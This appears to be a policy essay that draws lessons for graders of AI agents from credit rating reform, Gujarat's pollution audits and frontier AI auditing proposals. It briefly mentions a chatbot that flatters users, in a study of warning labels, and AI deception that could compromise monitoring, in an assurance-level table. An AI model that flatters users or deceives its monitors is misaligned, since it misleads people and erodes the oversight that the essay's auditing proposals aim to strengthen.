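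Warning labels seem to change what people think of an AI system more than how it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels that disclosed this tendency reduced trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would return, but had little effect on how far people accepted the chatbot's advice. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no measurable difference.

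In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of readers believed the labels saying whether a person or an AI had written the message, the labels did not significantly change how persuasive it was.

These participants had already begun the conversation or were reading the message. Most buyers would see a grade earlier, while choosing an agent, and it might matter more then. It may do less to make them check the agent's work once they have started using it.

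Results for certificates conflict. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found no effect from AI certification labels, and research on online shops in which seals increased trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) found in interviews that labels could ease people's worries about their data, but that worries about a model's performance were harder to address. Performance is a large part of the risk for an agent that pays invoices.

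### A letter or a fuller label

The best argument for letter grades is that people notice them. Los Angeles already had inspection scores, but restaurants' revenue responded to them only after restaurants posted letter grades in their windows. Few people will read a long test report before choosing a shopping agent. If the graders are honest and the agents differ widely, a letter gives people most of the information they need to choose well.

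A grader can keep the letter and put four short facts beside it. For an invented payments agent with a B, they might be:

| Fact | Example | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 84, probably between 74 and 94 | Thinking that an 80 is clearly better than a 79 |
| Task | Paying invoices up to $5,000 from approved suppliers | Relying on the grade for a job with different risks |
| Date and version | October 12, 2026, version 3.1 | Relying on a test of software that has since changed |
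| What the grader did not test | Long tasks, work with other agents | Taking a narrow check for approval of the whole product |

In the example, a standard error of 5 points gives a range from C to A. A vendor might dislike that range, but it describes the evidence better than the B does.

More information won't necessarily correct readers' mistakes. Kim and Martin gave some participants the city's explanation of its score categories and the share of restaurants in each. For scores of 71 to 75, the average guess of how many had a high-risk violation rose only from 33% to 35%, when the true figure was 91%. Participants who saw only the shares did worse, guessing 29%. A plain statement that 91 out of 100 such restaurants had a high-risk violation might have worked better, but the experiment did not include one.

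The placement of warnings also matters. TRUSTe warned users in its terms and conditions not to rely on its certifications, but few people who saw the seal on a checkout page would have read those terms. A list of untested risks should therefore appear next to the grade and be short enough to read there. Software that checks an agent before dealing with it doesn't need a short list, so graders could give it the complete one.

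## What the Dodd-Frank reforms changed

After 2008, Congress was unwilling to rely on credit rating agencies to improve their ratings themselves. It rewrote the law governing the agencies in the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, which President Obama signed on July 21, 2010. The part on ratings (Title IX, Subtitle C) addressed most of the faults that investigators had found, but its main provisions had very different outcomes.

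| Section | Fault it addressed | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 932 | Poor records and weak controls | Yearly SEC examinations, more disclosure | In force |
| 933 | Investors' lawsuits rarely reached trial | An easier standard for bringing a case | In force, little used |
| 938 | One symbol for different risks | Consistent use of rating symbols | In force |
| 939A | Federal rules that depended on ratings | Removal of ratings from those rules | Partly done |
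| 939B | Agencies' special access to companies' secrets | End of an exemption | Exemption gone, access largely intact |
| 939F | Issuers choosing their own raters | A study of assigning raters | Study published, no system adopted |
| 939G | Agencies' exemption from liability as experts | Repeal of the exemption | Set aside for asset-backed securities |

### Yearly examinations

Section 932 created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC. It opened in June 2012 and must examine every recognised agency at least once a year. Agencies must also document their internal controls, disclose their methods and the performance of their past ratings, and publish any outside firm's checks of the loans behind a security. The SEC adopted detailed rules in August 2014. They require chief executives to report on the controls every year and each rating announcement to include paperwork showing that the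 agency's other business with the client did not influence the rating, according to *Rating agencies must report on controls under new SEC rules*.

A staff report from the SEC (2025) lists apparent violations at eight of the ten agencies that the office examined in 2024. They included these:

- At a large agency, an analyst voted on a company's rating while owning its securities.
- A medium-sized agency failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to one entity's rating, although several committees reviewed it in that time.
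- One large agency and one medium-sized agency kept no record of why a rating on an asset-backed security differed materially from the model's result.
- At a small agency, a senior employee who helped to sell ratings told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and the agency then called an unscheduled committee meeting.

The agencies reported the first two themselves, which suggests that the controls catch some mistakes. The missing records are more worrying, because undocumented changes to a model's result were one of the main problems with CDO ratings. Still, in 2024 the SEC's examiners mostly found agencies breaking procedures that existed, which is an improvement on 2008, when they found that no agency had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs.

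Thomas Butler, the office's director, went further in 2013, saying that the SEC's "vigilant oversight is improving compliance", as Private Banker International reported. Partnoy disagrees. The 2015 examinations found that a large agency had repeatedly used the wrong methods for mortgage securities, and that another had changed its models' results without properly recording the reasons. The office recommended remedies but disciplined nobody and didn't name the agencies, and the SEC refused Partnoy's Freedom of Information Act request for their names. *Credit Rating Agencies: Regulation and Liability* (Bradshaw, 2020) reviewed later examination reports and also concluded that the office does not deter misconduct.

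Withholding the agencies' names is hard to defend. The 2024 findings still appear under headings such as "Large NRSRO #1", so an investor who reads about the analyst's securities can't tell whether to be more careful with Moody's, S&P or Fitch.

Examinations are also limited because the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Examiners can check whether an agency followed its method but not whether the method works. The SEC warns that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves. Some users rely on registration anyway, including state insurance regulators, who have accepted ratings from any registered agency. Section 932 lets the SEC suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate that class with integrity, but the SEC seems never to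 have done so over inaccurate ratings.

### Fines under the new rules

The SEC has also fined agencies and publicly named them. In 2018 Moody's paid $15 million over weak controls on the models it used to rate mortgage securities. It paid about $1 million more for rating some complex securities with symbols that had a different meaning in its other ratings. GlobalCapital's *SEC fine no panacea for ratings risk* noted that the smaller fine was the first use of section 938, which requires agencies to apply their symbols consistently. That fine is also one of the few to address the problem Cornaggia and colleagues measured, that an A on one kind of debt meant a far higher risk than an A on another.

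In 2022 S&P paid $20 million because its commercial staff had pressured the analysts rating a jumbo mortgage security. In 2024 six agencies together paid more than $49 million because they had not kept work messages that employees sent on personal phones and through other outside channels.

These amounts are small for the largest firms. In 2015, Moody's had revenue of about $3.5 billion and an operating margin of 42%, so its 2018 fines equalled about four days of operating profit at the 2015 rate. A large agency could treat such penalties as an ordinary expense, though a fine may matter more to a smaller agency, and bad publicity may cost more than the fine.

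The federal rules on rating agencies do not seem to have changed significantly in 2025 or 2026. The number of registered agencies has risen from 10 to 11, according to the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request*. In March 2026 the SEC denied Egan-Jones a temporary exemption from the rule against rating a client that supplies 10% or more of an agency's yearly revenue. The firm had wanted the exemption because one client had requested an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

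### Lawsuits by investors

Before 2010, investors who sued a rating agency for fraud had to show that it knew a rating was false or had recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Few could do so without the agency's internal documents, which they could demand only once a judge had let the case proceed. The agencies also argued, often successfully, that ratings were opinions protected by the Constitution as free speech.

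Section 933 lets an investor's case proceed if the investor shows strong grounds for believing that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security reasonably, or to verify the facts behind its rating with an independent source. This standard closely fits the mortgage ratings, because Moody's had not verified the loan data. The section also removed the agencies' legal protection for forward-looking statements and exposed them to the same penalties as accounting firms and securities analysts.

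Partnoy found no major case against the large agencies under the new standard by early 2017. This is only weak evidence that the standard failed, since no second collapse of highly rated securities had given investors reason to sue. An older case shows what investors can find once a judge lets them see the documents. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors sued over Cheyne, an investment vehicle that S&P and Moody's had rated highly in 2005. They found that S&P's lead analyst had written of the figures behind the rating that "there is no science behind it", and the agencies later settled.

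The largest penalties also concerned ratings from before the crisis. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department and a group of states, and in January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million. The federal case against S&P relied on a 1989 law about fraud affecting banks, so it was not a result of Dodd-Frank. Partnoy thinks both settlements had little effect on how the agencies behave.

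### Expert liability and the Ford Credit letter

Before a company sells securities to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC. If the statement quotes an expert, such as an auditor, the expert must consent. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the expert is then liable for false statements unless it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe they were true. SEC Rule 436(g) had exempted the recognised rating agencies from this liability since 1982. Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act ended the exemption as soon as that Act took effect.

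The agencies responded by refusing consent. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the ratings out of their registration statements. But sellers of asset-backed securities, such as those backed by mortgages or car loans, could not, because a separate SEC rule required them to disclose whether a sale depended on a minimum rating, as it usually did. Without the agency's consent, they couldn't disclose the rating and so couldn't register the sale.

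Ford's finance company was about to sell $1.08 billion of securities backed by car loans. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* (2010), the sale stopped when S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. Another issuer reportedly pulled a sale too.

The SEC gave way on July 22, the day after Obama signed the Act. Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that issuers could omit ratings for six months. The SEC's staff sent Ford a no-action letter to that effect, which meant they would not recommend punishing it for this breach of the rules. Ford then went ahead with its sale.

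The relief was due to end in January 2011, but the agencies were still refusing consent in November 2010, so the staff extended it "pending further notice" in a second letter, SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). It was still in force in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it, in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022). The SEC does not seem to have issued a notice ending it since then. House Republicans tried to restore the old exemption, as GlobalCapital's *Republicans Move To Reinstate Credit-Rater Liability Exemption* reported, but Congress never did. Agencies therefore have no exemption from expert liability by law, but they avoid that liability in practice because issuers leave their ratings out of prospectuses.

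Investors could still see the ratings, so they lost only the legal protection. Fitch, for example, published its own report on the Ford securities before the sale. Partnoy sees this as a reversal of power in which private firms refused to comply with a law and the regulator let them. The SEC had defended the relief in its second letter in 2010, arguing that registration protects investors and that nobody could sell registered asset-backed securities without the relief.

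If the SEC had waited, a smaller agency might have consented for a higher fee, or issuers might have moved to private sales with less disclosure. Nobody knows which would have happened, because the standoff lasted about a day. The agencies were in a strong position because a rule required ratings and no other firm was ready to supply them on the new terms.

### Access to private information

Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, stops companies from giving important information to selected investors and analysts without telling everyone. Section 939B of Dodd-Frank removed the rating agencies' exemption from this rule. Raymond McDaniel of Moody's had told Congress that the agency could manage without the exemption because it had operated for 90 years before the rule existed.

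The SEC deleted the exemption but pointed out in a footnote that companies could still share nonpublic information with anyone who agreed to keep it confidential. The agencies adjusted their policies accordingly, and Partnoy concludes that nothing changed.

A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) found evidence that companies shared less bad news with the agencies after Dodd-Frank revised Reg FD, and that downgrades became less timely. If so, companies' lawyers may have been more cautious than the new rule required. The result would also support the usual defence of the issuer-pays model, that agencies learn useful information from their clients.

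### Whether corporate ratings improved

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, is the best-known test of the whole Act. It compares corporate bond ratings from 2006 to July 2010 with ratings from then until May 2012. If the threat of punishment had made agencies more careful, the later ratings should have been more accurate and downgrades more informative to investors.

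They found the opposite. After the Act, the odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high as for a comparable bond before it. (If 30% of bonds had been junk, this would raise the share to about 34%.) The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades:

| Average fall after a downgrade | Before the Act | After the Act |
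|---|---|---|
| Bond price | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Share price | 2.46% | 1.25% |

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. An agency may face a lawsuit if it rates a bond highly and the bond defaults, but nobody sues over a junk rating on a bond that pays in full. The agency can therefore protect itself by lowering ratings even when it has no bad news. Investors can't tell these defensive downgrades from real ones, so they react less to all of them. The bond market's reaction to downgrades shrank by about as much as one would expect if the agencies had added 56 downgrades without news for every 100 with news.

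The false warnings are the weakest part of the case, because most junk bonds do not default within a year and an agency that rates a bond BB isn't predicting that it will. The price reactions are better evidence. The effects were also stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which Dimitrov and colleagues take as a sign that Moody's and S&P were protecting valuable reputations. But that argument builds on Becker and Milbourn's work on Fitch, and later researchers dispute part of that work.

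Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, reached a more favourable result. They studied 1,180 rating events from 2003 to May 2014, divided into the periods before the crisis, during it and after the Act. Downgrades of simple companies' bonds moved prices by 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points more after the Act than before the crisis. The price effect of downgrades did not change significantly for complex companies, such as banks or firms with many lines of business.

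The different starting points probably explain part of the disagreement. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis in their "before" period, so a return to normal reactions afterward could look like a loss of information. They controlled for economic conditions and found that the effects grew as the Act's passage became more certain, but these controls may not remove all of the crisis's effects. Jankowitsch and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Toscano that found ratings were more informative after the Act.

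The second study fits the model in which an agency stops studying complex securities once rules make a high rating valuable enough. Dodd-Frank reduced that value, but perhaps only enough to make simple companies worth studying again. The improvement came mainly in bonds that insurers and mutual funds held little of. Those investors were still bound by rules or mandates that depended on ratings, so a high rating kept more of its value for the bonds they bought.

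There is also evidence that the reforms had drawbacks. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings, apparently because they feared a further downgrade.

None of these studies shows whether the Act improved ratings on mortgage securities, which had caused most of the damage. Dimitrov and colleagues excluded structured finance because the collapse of the private mortgage market and heavy government intervention prevented a clean comparison. Bradshaw proposes increasing liability further by letting investors sue for negligence as well as recklessness. The evidence from corporate ratings is a reason for caution, since agencies might respond by lowering their ratings rather than making them more accurate.

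### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators made the most progress. A bank must now decide for itself whether a bond's issuer has "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments", and must study complex securities more closely than simple ones. It may look at ratings but can't rely on them alone.

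The SEC changed its rule for money market funds, which hold very safe short-term debt. The old rule required 97% of a fund's securities to be rated in the top category. The new rule requires the fund's board to determine that each security carries minimal credit risk, after considering the issuer's finances, access to cash, ability to survive a shock and competitive position.

But Partnoy found many references to ratings still in place in 2017. Federal loans for highways and water projects required investment-grade ratings from two agencies, and in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission wrote a new rule with a BBB− threshold. The Act also did not cover state laws, foreign rules or private contracts. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, added a provision in 2015 that accepted only ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Los Angeles County, the state of West Virginia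 and the University of Miami all had investment policies with minimum ratings.

Partnoy and Bradshaw argue that this reliance keeps the agencies powerful whether or not their ratings are good. Partnoy notes that Moody's shares rose about 355% between the signing of the Act and January 2017, while the S&P 500 rose 112%. The rise shows that the reforms did not ruin the business, but it is poor evidence that the ratings were uninformative, because shares in a company with a useful product can also rise.

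Investors' use of ratings grew after Dodd-Frank. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income* examined the written mandates that tell bond fund managers what they may buy. By 2020, 94% of American funds and 65% of European ones used ratings in some way. In both places, the share that did not use them had fallen by almost half since 2010.

Habit can explain why an old mandate keeps its wording, but it explains growth in the use of ratings less convincingly. The study suggests that investors need a simple limit on the risks a manager can take with their money and lack a practical alternative to ratings. This fits Mandel's defence of ratings better than Partnoy's criticism. It also means that deleting a rating from a rule does little if the people who follow the rule still need a substitute.

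*Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings and the Quality of the Corporate Information* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2019) found that after Dodd-Frank, companies became less likely to seek a third rating, usually from Fitch, and third ratings moved the market less. Some companies had probably bought a third rating to settle whether a bond was investment grade when Moody's and S&P disagreed. A third rating became less useful for this purpose once fewer rules depended on whether a bond was investment grade.

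### Assigning a rater to each deal

The Senate's version of the Act went further on conflicts of interest. In May 2010 senators voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board under the SEC choose which agency gave each structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid and could have bought further ratings, but it could not have picked the first agency or dropped it for being strict.

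The final Act replaced this plan with section 939F, which told the SEC to study it and then set up such a system if necessary. A-Team Insight reported that the SEC looked at having a utility or a self-regulatory body assign the agencies. The SEC sent its report to Congress in December 2012, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. It never set up a system, and GlobalCapital notes that issuers still pay whichever agency's rating they like best.

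Assignment should work well against both rating shopping and rating catering. In the earlier example with three honest graders, assigning one of them would cut the chance of an undeserved B from 40% to 16%. An assigned agency would also have less reason to please the issuer, because the issuer could not reward it with the next deal.

However, an agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to do it well. The board could give more deals to agencies with better records, but in 2006 there were almost no defaults by which to judge ratings of the newer mortgage securities. Assigning deals also may not prevent inflated ratings, because Lucas's study found that S&P's ratings stayed far too high even when there were almost no new subprime deals to win. Nobody has tried Franken's plan, so the strength of these objections is unknown.

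### The European rules

In 2011, the European Union made the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the sole supervisor of rating agencies, and it tightened its rules in 2013. Like the SEC, ESMA may not interfere with the content of ratings or methods. It names the firms it fines, such as Moody's, which paid €3.7 million in 2021 for failures in handling conflicts of interest involving its shareholders. Partnoy cites research finding that Moody's rated companies more favourably than S&P and Fitch did when its two large shareholders had important investments in those companies.

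Three European measures differ from the American ones:

- **Rotation.** An agency may generally rate new re-securitisations (pools made from other pools' tranches) from the same source for only four years, after which the issuer must change agency. The European Commission had first proposed rotation for ratings in general.
- **Civil liability.** Investors and issuers can claim damages if an agency breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence and this affects a rating.
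- **Reliance.** Banks, insurers, funds and other financial firms must make their own credit assessments and may not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings.

Rotation covers too little of the market to show whether it would work more widely. The growing use of ratings by European funds suggests that the third rule has not made ratings less important. It doesn't prove that the funds break the rule, since a fund may use ratings as one input among several.

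### The same measures for graders of AI agents

Examiners could check that an agent grader ran the tests it describes, kept the raw results and recorded its adjustments. Judging by the American experience, they would find many lapses but would not establish whether agents graded A are safer than those graded B. They could do more than the SEC by repeating a sample of the tests, which is far easier with software than with a pool of mortgages. Naming the grader in their findings would also help buyers more.

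Making graders liable for undeserved high grades could have the effect that Dimitrov and colleagues describe. In the earlier example of safe and unsafe agents, suppose that fear of lawsuits makes the grader stricter, so that the share of safe agents with an A falls from 90% to 50% and the share of unsafe ones from 10% to 2%. An A would then be worth 97 to a buyer instead of 92. But if a vendor pays for a safe agent before it knows the grade, its expected profit would fall from about 16 to about 2, because half the time it would have to sell the agent without an A, and an even slightly stricter grader would drive it out of the market.

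The European approach partly avoids this problem because an issuer can also sue over a rating that is too low. Similarly, a vendor of AI agents could claim damages if a grader skipped tests and marked its product down. But large vendors could threaten small graders with lawsuits over honest low grades, so the claim would have to depend on what the grader did, not on whether the vendor liked the result.

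The main lesson of the Ford Credit episode is that it would be safer to settle a grader's liability before any rule makes its grades necessary. If a law first required companies to buy only graded agents and later made graders liable, the graders could block sales by withholding their grades, as the rating agencies did. They would not have that power while buyers could still buy ungraded agents.

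This is also a good time to limit regulatory reliance on agent grades, because hardly any rules refer to them yet. But the experience of bond funds suggests that banning mechanical reliance would change little unless buyers had another way to judge an agent. A large company could test an agent on its own tasks, but a small one might have no better option than the grade, much like a fund investor who needs a simple limit on a manager's risks.

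Assigning graders at random would require no record of past failures and would stop a vendor from choosing the most generous grader. The vendor could still test many versions of its agent in private and submit only the one most likely to pass, so the assigned grader would have to test the version that customers receive and retest it after each important update.

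## Safeguards proposed for those who grade AI agents

Section 939F of Dodd-Frank led only to a study of assigning a rating agency to each structured security. Around the same time, a similar idea had a proper trial in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. That trial is still the best evidence for any of the safeguards proposed for graders of AI agents.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

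Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
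- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants still chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a full audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but when the colleges measured the same thing, 59% of plants were over it.

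Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, though a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator was much more likely to impose harsh penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant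 exceeded it by less than half. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports mainly where they expected the regulator to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The trial was also short, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

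The same safeguards could reduce both rating shopping and payment bias in agent grades, because a vendor could not choose a lenient grader or reward one with next year's fee. But repeat tests would find bias more slowly than they did in Gujarat unless the grader was making up results. Suppose a grader adds 5 points to every score, and random errors in both its tests and the repeat tests have a standard deviation of 5 points. A checker would need about 16 repeat tests for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If the checker repeats a fifth of all tests, the grader would have to grade about 80 agents first, and Adversa's whole ranking covers only a little over 100.

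Gujarat could also impose the new rules because the law already required the audits, though roughly 30% of plants still filed no report in a given year. No law requires a vendor to have its agent graded, so a vendor that disliked its assigned grader could opt out of grading. A group of large customers could agree to buy only agents graded by an assigned grader, but somebody would still have to organise and fund the pool.

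### Accreditation or liability

Gujarat's auditors already had to renew a certificate from the regulator every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike it off for false reports. Under these rules, auditors still misreported nearly three readings in ten.

That is a problem for Langenbucher's proposal to rely on accreditation rather than strict liability. Under strict liability, a certifier pays for harm even if it was careful. Langenbucher objects that AI laws are too vague for anyone to predict how a court would rule, which makes insurance expensive. A certifier usually sees only part of a system, so it is often not the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Fear of lawsuits may also lead certifiers to demand more than the law requires.

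Langenbucher models accreditation on the European Union's notified bodies, which a public authority approves to check products. Under the AI Act, a notified body must have competent staff and be independent of both the company it checks and that company's competitors. Its staff may not help design the systems it checks, and it may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. A similar rule for agent graders could stop a company from grading agents while selling security services to those agents' vendors.

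The breast implant case tests both approaches. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for PIP's implants, had no general duty under European law to check PIP's records, although a patient who sued it argued that delivery notes and invoices in those records would have revealed the industrial silicone. Each country could decide when a certifier must pay damages. Germany's highest civil court held that TÜV could rely on the documents PIP supplied, while French court rulings made compensation possible for thousands of victims.

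The courts disagreed about the same certifier's conduct under the same European directive, which supports Langenbucher's point about unpredictability. But TÜV was already an approved body, so the case also counts against accreditation. European rules adopted after the scandal require unannounced visits, much like the colleges' visits in Gujarat. Accreditation seems to need specific duties like this, and someone to check that the certifier performs them.

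Liability also compensates people, which accreditation can't do. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but Langenbucher notes that the Act does not make clear whether the policy must cover injured third parties or only claims by the client. Accreditation doesn't stop companies from shopping for graders either, because those that need a notified body can normally choose among them. It mainly removes the worst graders, but it requires a supervisor and makes it harder for new graders to start.

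*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that has overseen company auditors since the Enron scandal. The new body could give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. It could also withdraw accreditation. The paper also proposes some legal protection for auditors, because a developer might sue over an honest but damaging result. This protection would depend on good practice, and the paper warns against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

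### Independence and access

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. These audits would cover the whole company, including its security and internal decisions, so applying the proposal to letter grades for agents extends it beyond its original scope. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would have to follow such rules, and two work for AIUC.

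Its rules on independence mainly address payment bias. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company under audit, and the auditing firm should keep consulting separate from audits. Staff should wait before moving between auditors and developers. The firm should also avoid depending on one client. Other fields often limit each client to 10 or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. At 15%, a new grader would need at least seven clients of equal size, so it would break the rule with its first client. Brundage and colleagues recognise a similar problem for frontier auditors, who have few possible clients, and suggest that the limit may have to be higher. Strict rules on shareholdings would also exclude the many experts who own shares in AI companies.

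AEF-1 is a standard for evaluations of frontier AI from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators must be free to choose their own methods, their pay must not depend on the result, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The standard also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, and any limits on access or publication. If agent grades came with these disclosures, buyers would know whether a vendor could have blocked the result, but not how many other results it had blocked.

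Good rules on independence do not help a grader that can see too little. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

| Level | Typical length and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
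| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, interviews, internal records | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

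In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable, and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

An assurance level is separate from the verdict, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a system is unsafe. A grade for an agent could have both parts, such as "B, limited assurance". This would help prevent misreading, and the greater access required for higher levels should reduce measurement error. RiskRubric's first version would probably fall below the first level, because it used no internal information. AIUC-1 comes closer to the second level because its auditors see code and logs, but they study one product rather than the whole company.

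There is little direct evidence that the levels would make audits more accurate, and the cost is a serious obstacle. Auditing 100 agents at the first level would cost $30 million to $60 million at these prices. Part of that cost could be shared across agents built on the same base model, but Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a test of one component as a test of the whole system. Narrower audits of agents should be cheaper, but they would also justify less confidence.

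They also propose that a certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changes significantly, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviews the change. This is a good way to deal with outdated grades, although there is no agreed definition of a significant change. It could also create a cliff effect if an update to one base model suspended the grades of hundreds of agents on the same day. In most cases, a flag with a short deadline for retesting would be safer than immediate withdrawal.

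### Insurers that grade what they insure

Brundage and colleagues don't think fixed fees are enough, because an auditor that wants repeat business may still go easy on a client. Their alternatives include having auditors paid by insurers, by large customers, or from a fund that a regulator runs or the whole industry finances. They particularly favour research on payment by insurers, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

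AIUC's founders also rely on an insurer's incentives. But the vendor is still the auditor's client under AIUC-1, whereas Brundage and colleagues propose that the insurer hire the auditor.

How much the insurance helps depends on how much of the loss the certifier bears. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a certifier earns $30,000 from passing it:

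| Who pays for the harm | Certifier's expected loss | Is a careless pass profitable? |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier pays all of it | $500,000 | No |
| The policy pays at most $1 million, all from the certifier | $50,000 | No |
| Same policy, but other insurers take 80% of the risk | $10,000 | Yes |

In a hypothetical example with a policy limit of $1 million, the certifier would profit from a careless pass unless it kept at least 60% of the risk. AIUC could make its argument much more convincing by publishing its policy limits and the share of losses it keeps.

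An insurer that bears every insured loss may still accept a risky agent for a higher premium, and it has no direct stake in harm outside the policy, such as harm to people who never make a claim. A financial stake also doesn't guarantee good judgement, as AIG showed when it insured mortgage CDOs and nearly collapsed. An insurer of agents could likewise face claims from many clients at once if they use the same base model.

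A record of insurance claims also takes years to build, and companies may rely on a certificate before then. In September 2026, Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, announced that it was adding AIUC-1 to its product. Neither AIUC nor its partners seem to have published figures on how often certified agents lead to claims.

### What graders should have to disclose

Disclosure costs less than most of these reforms, and graders can start before a law requires it. It would work best against ratings shopping if graders registered every test before it began, with the agent's version and the name of whoever ordered it. A vendor that commissioned five tests could then not present the best result as the only one. Singh and colleagues similarly proposed that Chatbot Arena publish every score. Brundage and colleagues also recommend recording the questions, measures and pass marks in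 advance, so that an auditor can't adjust them after seeing the results.

Even with a registry, a vendor can practise in private if the test method is public, and register only when it expects to pass. Vendors might also avoid testing an agent they have doubts about if every bad score became public. A grader could reduce this problem by letting the vendor fix the fault and retest before publication, then publishing both scores together.

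Graders should keep withdrawn grades on the record too. Suppose 100 agents have an A, ten of them cause serious harm within a year, and vendors withdraw eight of those ten from the scheme. The grader's current list would have two failures among 92 agents, a rate of 2.2%, although the true rate was 10%.

A failure rate for each grade would be the most useful disclosure, because it would show buyers what an A has meant in practice. It is also the hardest to produce. The grader needs reports from customers, and would need about 70 failures to show that agents with a B fail twice as often as those with an A. In the meantime, the grader could publish its counts along with their uncertainty. For example, if none of 12 agents with an A has failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

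Full disclosure of the tests would make them easier to game. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep some methods private, and developers to promise not to train on test material. Langenbucher proposes publishing testing standards and methods in general terms, but only a certificate or score for each company. A grader could probably satisfy both proposals by publishing the scope, scoring rules and pass marks but keeping the individual tasks secret.

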